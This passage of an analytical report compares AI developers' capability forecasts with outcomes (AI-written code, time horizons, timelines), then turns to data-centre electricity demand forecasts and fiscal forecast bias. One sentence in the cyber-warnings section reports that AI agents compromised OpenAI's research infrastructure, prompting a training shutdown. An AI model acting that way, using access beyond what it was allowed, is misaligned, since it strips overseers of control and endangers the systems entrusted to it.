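The forecast did worse outside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) cites a study in the journal *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions American programmers posted on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Compared with that figure, the forecast has a signed error of +210%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's count, and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Two other sources count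 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) uses GitHub's own data, and AI World (2026) studied a million open-source projects.

| What someone counted | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50%, then over 80% | October 2025, May 2026 |
| New code at Google | 50%, then 75% | Fall 2025, April 2026 |
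| New code, in the JetBrains survey | 47% | 2026 |
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | About 29% | Study of January 2026 |
| GitHub pull requests that began with an AI agent's draft | 17%, then over 40% | March 2026, September 2026 |
| Pull requests to critical open-source software with an agent as co-author | 2%, then 10% | October 2025, May 2026 |

None of these counts had reached 90% when the forecast came due, so the forecast was wrong by all of them. But in May 2026 one count stood at 10% and another above 80%, so a forecaster who says "the code" without naming a count can later choose a more favorable one.

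Amodei qualified his forecast about AI-written code. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". He later told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with, then added that this held "on many teams", not uniformly. Journalists reported the first statement but not the qualification. When The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude how the forecast had fared, the answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)".

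Redwood was more concerned by Anthropic's reluctance to admit its forecast was wrong than by the error itself, because Anthropic's plan for handling catastrophic risk depends on people believing what it says about its models. Redwood asked the company to publish a precisely defined figure for the share of its code written by AI, and Anthropic did so in 2026. That figure, over 80%, covers only lines merged into production code. According to a footnote, the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders had quoted includes scripts and experimental code.

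One such miss should change a reader's view only a little. Redwood took Amodei's median date to be about four and a half months away, which suggests he gave the event a 65% chance within six months and the actual outcome, no event, 35%. Redwood's author had expected no event and estimated a gain of "a little over 1 bit" over him. One bit means that the winner gave the actual outcome twice the probability the loser did, so a little over 70% here. Ten independent forecasts with the same result would put the ratio of the two sides' probabilities at about 1,000 to 1, but only if somebody wrote down ten forecasts from both sides. Redwood also guessed that AI would reach 90% of Anthropic's code after nine to fifteen months. That guess was close, since the company's conservative count was above 80% in the fourteenth month.

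The forecast also meant less than it seemed to. Even if it had come true, an official would have been wrong to conclude that nine in ten programmers would be out of work. Redwood thought that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI, which the company suspects is also too high.

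### An intern by September

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman set OpenAI the goal of creating an automated research intern (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

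Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Much of the evidence is about how much OpenAI used AI agents, which could be high even if the agents did poor work. By mid-August the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on agents at public prices, and the research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

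OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

Outside evidence is more favorable to the company than its critics were. In METR's November tests, described below, the best public models completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, or a little over three working days. That fits "a few days" if an intern may fail half the time, but not if an intern is expected to finish a day's work without correction.

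### Two versions of one forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. Its web page about the submission stated that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The document sent to the government, Anthropic (2025), stated only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Events could prove the public version wrong, but not the one given to the officials who had to act on it. The company may have had innocent reasons for the difference, since formal submissions tend to be edited carefully.

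The web page defines the systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and being able to use every interface available to a person working on a computer. AI has come a long way towards that standard in mathematics, most obviously with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Meeting it in most disciplines would require much more, and the forecast period runs until early 2027.

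Clark's forecasts are less precise. *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark* (2026) reports on a lecture he gave in Oxford on May 21, 2026, in which he said he expected an AI-assisted Nobel within twelve months, AI-run companies making millions within eighteen months, two-legged robots helping tradespeople within two years, and AI that designs its own successors by the end of 2028. The report describes the Nobel forecast as a prize in one place and a "Nobel-grade discovery" in another. Nobel committees announce their prizes in October and usually reward work that is years old, so a prize by May 2027 is much less likely than a discovery that deserves one.

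### What a time horizon measures

Forecasts of AI ability need a scale, and the most quoted is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then had each model attempt the same tasks, fitted a curve to the model's success rate against the time people took, and found where the curve crossed 50%.

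A hypothetical model might complete 95% of the tasks that take a person fifteen minutes, 70% of those that take two hours, 50% of those that take five hours and 20% of those that take twenty. Its time horizon is five hours because it completes half of the tasks of that length. The model might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it works. Anthropic confused the two when it wrote in its essay that METR found one Claude model "could work for" at least 16 hours.

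Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and a model released a year later had a horizon of about an hour and a half. In the November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Estimates of long horizons are much less certain than estimates of short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so the 12-hour and 27-hour estimates aren't directly comparable and don't show that horizons doubled only once in nine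 months.

METR's time horizons also come from the kind of task AI does best, where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning. METR's update added work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised by these results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* had earlier objected to people posting the graph, which measures software tasks, as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the world's office workforce.

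On this scale Anthropic's June 2026 forecasts look sound. Tasks that take a person days did come into range within the year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 27-hour horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and two working weeks in less than six, which would be enough to meet the forecast for 2027. But Anthropic was extending METR's trend line, which required no inside knowledge.

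### How outsiders did

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters and specialists estimated when AI would reach various milestones. One was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The specialists were closer to the technology and gave the higher estimate, but it was still far too low. Steinhardt's experiment had the same pattern.

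On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the pace might have picked up, Cotra raised the figure to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which made the forecast about 11% too low. So far, the forecast has been more accurate than Cotra thought in March, although METR has since changed its tasks and a stronger model could still appear before the year ends.

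The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has graded its own predictions more thoroughly than any developer has. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, used to work at OpenAI, so the group is an outsider only in a loose sense. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they estimated that the pace was closer to 75%.

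The group's dates for the next milestones have moved about:

- In April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid 2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates.
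- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

A good forecaster may revise often as new evidence arrives, but outsiders shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. The IEA's solar forecasts failed that test because nearly every new edition raised them. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast later after its 2025 scenario, then earlier three times in 2026. Another one or two moves earlier would suggest that it reacts too slowly to new evidence.

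November's big move came from a single source, METR, which had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speedup of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI again caused 80% of the effect, the AI-driven speedup would be between about 1.2 and 2.4 times.

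Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, also brought his dates forward that month. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), he updates strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion of progress afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. He relied on the same METR assessment as the other outsider, so their two updates count as little more than one. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If METR or Anthropic misread it, both outsiders are wrong for the same reason.

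Not every outsider expected progress to be so fast. In late 2025, Redwood's author put the median date for full automation of research engineering at a leading AI company around the start of 2032, but said it might come before 2029. That forecast and the AI Futures Project's can't both be accurate, and by the end of 2027 it should be much clearer which one is.

### Warnings of harm

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons than it had used before. The company hadn't established that the model needed them, but added them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such weapons. In June OpenAI warned that its coming models would reach the level its safety framework calls High in biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known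 biological threats. A month later it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High, also as a precaution.

OpenAI's warning formally came true almost at once. But OpenAI itself made the decision that resolved it, and a precautionary label shows only that a company couldn't rule something out, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Outsiders could check this half of the forecast with laboratory trials of novices.

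The other half of the forecast, that people would use such a model to cause harm, is much harder to score, because a few years without such harm would fit both a false alarm and a warning that worked. The natural comparison is with an equally capable model that someone else releases without safeguards. Years without misuse of that model would suggest the warnings were exaggerated, while an attack using it would support them. Neither result would settle the matter, since would-be attackers may be rare either way, and no responsible government would run this test deliberately.

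Warnings about hacking are easier to check, because a flaw in a program exists whether or not anyone exploits it. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find flaws in important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that defenders now struggle to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. The capability is therefore real, but the amount of harm is still guesswork. If criminals would have found and used one in a thousand of those flaws, repairing them all would prevent about ten serious attacks, but if they would have used one in a hundred thousand, it would probably prevent none.

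OpenAI's cyber warning concerned its own systems. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On August 7 it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model "may have critical cyber capabilities" and moved work on the model into more secure environments. "May" and "preliminary" make that statement as hard to fault as Altman's "plausible", but the company's response can be measured. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, while increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Because total computing power fell little, the restriction is weaker evidence of alarm than the 59.2% drop alone would be. The July shutdown was more disruptive, and training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their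 work under the new controls.

Some warnings name no event. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required transparency from developers, partly so that evidence about the risks could build up. In a 2026 essay Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding rules, but that claim has no date by which it can be checked. His warning about jobs is more specific. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, but because he said "could", the forecast won't be strictly wrong even if neither has happened by then.

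None of these warnings has a signed error, so the record can't yet show whether developers exaggerate risks or play them down.

### Which way the errors fall

The capability forecasts do have errors, and developers' misses can be set beside those of people with less to gain.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI's share of Anthropic's merged code, autumn 2025 | 90% | About 50% | +80% |
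| *AI 2027* | Pace of progress in 2025, with the scenario's own pace as 100 | 100 | 65, later 75 | +54%, later +33% |
| Cotra | Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | −11% |
| Trend of 2019–2025 | Longest time horizon, end of 2026 | Just under 20 hours | 27 hours in November | About −26% or worse |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too low |

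Amodei, like Musk, erred in the direction that helps a company raise money. *AI 2027* erred in the same direction, although it was written by people with no model to sell. They believed, as the people who run AI companies do, that AI would soon transform the world, and that belief could explain both their error and Amodei's without any salesmanship. The forecasters least attached to fast progress predicted too little of it. In solar power, by contrast, even Greenpeace's scenarios were too low.

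Two misses by developers on the same side are very thin evidence of bias, since two would agree half the time by chance.

The best-known forecasts are also a poor sample. If an executive makes twenty forecasts, ten too high and ten too low, and reporters repeat the five boldest, those five will probably all be too high, and the executive will seem to exaggerate every time. Forecasts also become better known when they fail. Thousands of people know that AI wasn't writing 90% of the code in September 2025, but hardly anyone mentions that Anthropic's June 2026 forecast of day-long tasks came true. The five firm forecasts that fall due between early 2027 and the end of 2028 will be a somewhat fairer test because people wrote them down before anyone knew the results, though reporters probably noticed those for their boldness too.

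## Forecasts of electricity demand from data centres

Data centres house the computers that train and run AI models. AI developers often hedge about future models, but they have to specify how much electricity they want for data centres and when they want it. A company that asks a utility for 500 megawatts (MW) from 2029 is in effect forecasting its own growth. Utilities and grid operators already include such requests in official demand forecasts, and for about two years they and their regulators have been trying to correct those forecasts.

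### How one project becomes three

Forecasts of electricity demand can count the same data centre more than once. Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data centre and applies to three neighbouring utilities, planning to take the quickest offer. Each utility adds 500 MW to its forecast. The operator of the high-voltage grid across their territories adds up the forecasts and gets 1,500 MW. Rosner (2026), in *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks on Large Load Show Cause Orders*, writes that current rules give developers a reason to "shop around" like this. David Rosner is a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets. Developers often hide their other applications for competitive reasons, according to Levy (2025), in *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*, so the utilities may not know that they are counting the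 same project.

The one data centre that gets built will probably use less than its stated 500 MW. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the Californian utility PG&E that its data centres' peak use averaged about 67% of their stated capacity. At that rate, this one would use 335 MW at its peak, and the 1,500 MW forecast would have a signed error of +348%.

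| Party | What it does | MW it counts | What it gains from a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Asks three utilities to supply one data centre | 500 wanted, 1,500 requested | Three chances of an early connection |
| Each utility | Adds the request to its forecast | 500 | A return on whatever it builds |
| Grid operator | Adds up the utilities' forecasts | 1,500 | Less risk of a blackout |
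| State regulator | Approves power plants and lines | 1,500 | Less risk of a blackout, and new investment in the state |
| Other customers | Pay for the plants and lines | 335 used | Very little |

If power plants cost $2 million per MW, the regulators in this example approve $3 billion of plants to serve a customer that needs $670 million worth, and the utilities earn their return on the full $3 billion.

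In the mid-Atlantic states, a high forecast can raise electricity bills before the data centres it predicts are built. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plant owners are paid for promising to be available. PJM uses its demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, so a higher forecast raises the price that every plant owner receives. Wholesale power costs in the region rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that PJM's market monitor had counted by late August. Data centres accounted for 9% of those costs, or about $5 billion (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). Levy reports that customers were already paying to supply some data centres that didn't exist yet.

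### A long record of forecasting too much

American planners were overestimating electricity demand well before the AI boom. RMI's *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand*, an article from about 2017, found that for at least a decade their forecasts had been too high by an average of one percentage point for each year ahead, so a ten-year forecast was about 10% too high. RMI attributed the overestimates to utilities' profits, the economy's falling energy use per dollar of output, and planners' greater fear of blackouts than of idle plants.

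RMI promotes clean energy, and its article recommended batteries and other small projects instead of large power plants, so it had an interest too. But the EIA does not build power plants and also overestimated American energy use, which suggests that the profit motive explains only part of the error.

*Why data center growth forecasts are essential*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how forecasters in the Pacific Northwest assumed that electricity demand would keep growing 7% a year, as it had for twenty years. At that rate, demand doubles in about ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System began building five nuclear plants, but demand fell far short of the forecasts after the energy shocks of the 1970s, and the utility finished only one. In 1983 it announced that it couldn't repay $2.25 billion of bonds. Some customers still pay for the unfinished reactors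 in their monthly bills.

In 1999, Mark Mills, who later co-wrote the critique of the IEA's 2025 outlook, estimated in *The Internet Begins with Coal* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. The Greening Earth Society, a group founded by an association that supplies coal to utilities, published the paper. Mills and Peter Huber then projected in Forbes that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, who would later examine the IEA's solar projections, checked the 8% figure with colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Using the number of machines and the power each one drew, they found that the estimate was about eight times too high. The laboratory later estimated that data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023.

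### When the growth is real

A planner who learned from this record to distrust every forecast of growth would have done badly in the 2020s. According to the Bulletin, American electricity use has risen by more than 4% since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than in the previous fifteen years combined. DiGangi (2026) reports in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* that average weekly peaks in Texas stayed above a 2023 record for six weeks in the summer of 2026. Data centres are one cause, along with the state's growing population and economy.

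Underestimating demand can do more harm than overestimating it. During a heat wave in August 2020, California's demand rose above planners' targets, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, supply in PJM's region would fall short on more than 13 days a year by 2030 if data centres keep growing (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). Grid planners normally aim for no more than one such day in ten years.

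Planners also have to act before they know how many data centres will be built. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an average overhead power line takes more than ten, while a developer can build a data centre much faster. Some utilities say they have removed the doubtful projects from their forecasts. PPL, which serves central and eastern Pennsylvania, expects data centres to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. It told investors that the projects in its forecast are backed by contracts with financial commitments, often of tens of millions of dollars. Its chief executive, Vincent Sorgi, said the near-term risk of building too many power plants "simply does not exist". PPL gains if regulators believe this, but the contracts are better evidence than applications would be.

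### How far apart the forecasts are

Researchers mostly forecast the electricity that data centres use over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh), as in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) and a 2024 report to Congress by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Grid operators forecast the power that customers draw at the busiest moment, in gigawatts (GW), as in PJM's annual report and the *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid.

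| Forecaster | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | Growth of US data centre use, 2024–2030 | About 240 TWh |
| Lawrence Berkeley, 2024 | Total US data centre use in 2028 | 325–580 TWh, up from 176 TWh in 2023 |
| PJM, 2025 | Growth of data centre demand in its region, 2025–2030 | Up to about 30 GW |
| Texas utilities, 2024 | Growth of data centre demand in Texas by 2030 | 29.6 GW |
| Texas utilities, 2025 | The same | 78.0 GW |

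The Texas figure more than doubled in a year, partly because 17 utilities answered ERCOT's survey the second time, up from 7 the first.

A rough conversion shows that these forecasts can't all be right. One gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh. If the 78 GW of data centres forecast for Texas ran at 70% on average, they would use about 480 TWh, twice as much as the IEA expected data centres to add in the whole country. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, also published a wide range for American data centres, with the highest growth more than twice the lowest.

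In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that Texas would need 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times its peak of 85,508 MW. State rules required ERCOT to publish the forecast, but it said at the same time that it expected less growth. It also described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built", much as the IEA describes its scenarios. Most of the applications behind the forecast were at a very early stage. ERCOT (2026) reported that it hadn't yet received any studies for 321 GW of the requests from large customers, while the large customers already drawing power used 5.9 GW. By July people were discussing a doubling of demand by 2032, according to *ERCOT*, a report on the state's grid (Cobler, 2026).

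### Discounting the requests

Texas corrected its forecasts first by working out how much past applicants had actually used. Under a 2023 state law, the forecast had to include projects with no signed contract if an officer of the local utility vouched for them in a letter. ERCOT checked these letters against events. Of the demand that officers had said would arrive in 2024, only 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 had used only 49.8% of the power they requested. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the two rates:

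100 MW requested × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW counted

Projects with signed contracts still counted in full. The state's regulators allowed ERCOT to use the lower forecast in June 2025.

This discount can correct for duplicate requests without identifying them. If officers had vouched for all three requests in the earlier example, ERCOT would have counted 27.6% of 1,500 MW, or 414 MW, fairly close to the 335 MW that the data centre would use. But the rates come from projects planned before the AI rush, and some of the missing demand may only have been delayed. A flat discount also treats serious and speculative projects alike, and a utility that expects the discount could ask for more to offset it, as the developer does in the cheap talk example.

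Bessasparis and colleagues explain that Georgia Power assigns each project its own probabilities for whether the customer will choose Georgia, when it will arrive and how much power it will take. A computer then simulates thousands of possible outcomes, and the company uses the median. The company's judgement of each project still determines the result, so outsiders would need to see the probabilities to check the result.

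In 2026 ERCOT offered the regulators a choice between an updated version of its historical discount and a new method called Batch Zero. They chose Batch Zero, which ERCOT had recommended. Under this method, ERCOT studies all projects of 75 MW or more together, instead of one at a time, and sorts them by how far they have progressed. It counts mature projects in full, puts some others into a study of how much power the grid can supply, and defers the rest. ERCOT (2026) expected roughly 100 GW or more to qualify out of more than 450 GW requested.

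On August 3, when the method had only just come into use, Governor Greg Abbott halted data centre approvals until the state had audited every project seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT aims to finish the audit this month, and its officials said the pause could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

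### Asking developers what else they have requested

In September 2025 Rosner, then FERC's chairman, wrote to the six regional grid operators it oversees. *Chairman Rosner's Letter to RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Forecasting* asked how they verify that a project will start operating, whether they screen all requests by the same objective criteria, how they estimate the power a customer will actually use, and how they avoid counting a project twice. Rosner noted that improving a forecast by even a few percentage points could affect billions of dollars of investment and customer bills. The letter did not order the grid operators to do anything, but they had to explain their methods to their regulator.

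A Texas law passed in 2025 requires data centre developers to disclose whether they have requested power elsewhere in the state, but not whether they have requested it in other states, such as Oklahoma. PJM now requires its utilities to ask large customers about duplicate requests (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). It has also hired an outside consultant, Charles River Associates, for the first time. The consultants built one forecast from national demand for computing and another from individual projects, then reconciled the two, according to a presentation by Stover and Patria (2026). Since a project in two utilities' forecasts can appear only once in the national total, a large gap between the two would be a warning sign of double counting.

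The Data Center Coalition, which represents companies such as Google and Meta, supports stricter checks on applications. Developers' interests differ, and speculative applications delay those that intend to build, so these developers gain when utilities screen applications more carefully.

### Making developers pay

Ohio went further and made developers pay for exaggerated requests. In 2025 its regulators approved a rule for the utility AEP Ohio under which new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they request for 12 years, whether or not they use it. A developer that requests 500 MW must pay for at least 425 MW. If it signed for the same project in three places under such a rule and used 335 MW in total, it would pay for at least 1,275 MW.

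Requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after the new minimum payment rule. Bessasparis and colleagues say only that the rule may have been the cause. Georgia Power's list of expected large customers also shrank by 6 GW between the second and third quarters of 2025, as projects dropped out, so some of Ohio's applicants might have left anyway. Others may have moved their plans to another state, which would shrink Ohio's forecast but not the country's. Still, a drop of more than half soon after the rule is the best evidence so far that a minimum payment removes weak applications.

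PJM tightened its rules for its January 2026 forecast. It sorted projects into "firm" and "non-firm" according to their commitments, assumed that a data centre takes at least three years to reach full demand, and counted only 70% of its final capacity unless the utility could justify more (PJM 2026). These checks helped cut the forecast of peak demand in 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, according to Utility Dive, although PJM also lowered its forecasts for electric cars and the economy. In the same edition, PJM raised its long-range forecast to about 222 GW in 2036.

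| Place | What changed | Effect | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | Minimum payment of 85% for 12 years | Requests fell from 30 GW to 13 GW | Developers moved elsewhere or gave up anyway |
| PJM, January 2026 | Stricter vetting of projects | 2028 forecast fell by 4.4 GW | New figures for electric cars and the economy |
| PJM, autumn 2026 | Utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers | Planned emergency purchase may fall from 6,800 MW to 630 MW | The utilities' reasons may vary |
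| Texas | Batch Zero sorts projects by maturity | About 100 GW or more of 450 GW expected to qualify | Deferred projects may return later |

The emergency purchase in the table is extra generating capacity that PJM planned to buy because it feared a shortage. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase could shrink by more than 90% (Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor still don't trust the forecast. In November they asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast, and warned that holding the auction on schedule could cost customers billions (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Customers' representatives have as much reason to want a low forecast as utilities have to want a high one, and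 a forecast that left out every data centre would certainly be too low.

FERC has since taken up the same approach. In June 2026 it told the six grid operators to respond to a set of proposals. Applicants would have to show more commitment at each stage, and large customers would pay for the equipment built for them even if they never connect. More than half the states already have special terms for large customers. It's too early to know how the federal proposals will affect the forecasts.

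### Why these errors are easier to correct

Planners can correct forecasts of data centre demand because they can eventually compare them with metered use. Demand is measured in megawatts, so checking a forecast doesn't require anyone to judge whether a data centre is "powerful" or "transformative". PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (May 2026) compared the utilities' adjustments for large customers with the power those customers were using. Results also come sooner than for oil companies' forecasts for 2050. ERCOT could test letters about 2024 by February 2025, and in 2026 it could check projects that had promised to connect by March of that year.

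Planners can put more trust in an application for power if it commits the developer to a minimum payment, just as a company's warning is more believable when the company loses something by issuing it. Opposing interests also help, because consumer advocates have good reason to find duplicate applications that a utility would rather not look for.

These advantages shrink as forecasts look further ahead. PJM requires firm commitments for the early years of its forecast but accepts non-firm projects for the later ones, and the early figures were the ones that fell. Utilities usually recover the cost of a plant over several decades, so Ohio's 12 years of payments leave other customers with the remaining risk.

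Deposits and minimum payments also don't correct an honest mistake that every developer shares. If the whole industry overestimates how much computing its customers will buy, developers will sign the contracts, pay the deposits and pass every check, and the forecast will still be too high.

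## Safeguards that have reduced forecast bias in other fields

Electricity planners have been correcting inflated requests for about two years. Budget officials, transport departments, medical journals and financial regulators have dealt with slanted forecasts for much longer, and researchers have measured how well some of the remedies worked. In each field, the forecaster had a clear reason to bias the forecast in one direction. A finance minister wants to put off raising taxes, a railway's promoters want approval to build it, a research team wants its treatment to work, and a bank wants investors to buy its clients' shares.

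### Taking the budget forecast away from the minister

A government that forecasts its deficit will shrink on its own can avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The American and British governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear, and their three-year forecasts were too high by around 3% of GDP, about the size of their average deficits.

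Optimism about economic growth explains much of this. When an economy grew one percentage point faster than forecast, the budget typically came out better by about half a percent of GDP. A minister whose deficit is 1% of GDP above a legal limit can therefore meet the limit on paper by adding two percentage points to forecast growth, without changing taxes. Governments were also more optimistic during booms, which they tended to assume would continue.

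Limits on deficits can make deficit forecasts worse. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the 2008 financial crisis only one euro government had ever forecast a deficit above the limit two years ahead, although several exceeded it. When a euro country's deficit was already above 3%, its forecast for the next year was more optimistic by 1.7% of GDP than that of a comparable country outside the euro.

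Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, after it had strengthened its budget rules. Frankel suggests that the Canadian government wanted to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Euro governments could avoid embarrassment for a while by publishing a favorable forecast, whereas Canada's had to worry about the actual deficit.

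Chile has expert panels make the estimates its ministers would be most tempted to skew. The country depends heavily on copper exports, so its budget looks healthy whenever copper is expensive. Since 2000 the government has had to set a target for the budget as it would look in a normal year. One panel estimates how far the economy is from its long-run path, and another estimates the long-run price of copper. The government may run a larger deficit than its target only if the economy or the copper price is below normal.

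Suppose Chile's experts put the long-run price of copper at $3 a pound, copper sells for $4, and the extra dollar brings in revenue worth 2% of GDP. The government has to save that 2%. If the finance minister could raise the long-run estimate to $4, the government could spend it. Chile saved most of the money from the copper boom of 2003 to 2008, which made the government unpopular. The government regained its popularity when it spent freely in the 2009 recession.

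From 1977 to 2009, Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance. Frankel credits the country's independent expert panels, but they existed for only the last ten of those years, so officials may already have been cautious before then.

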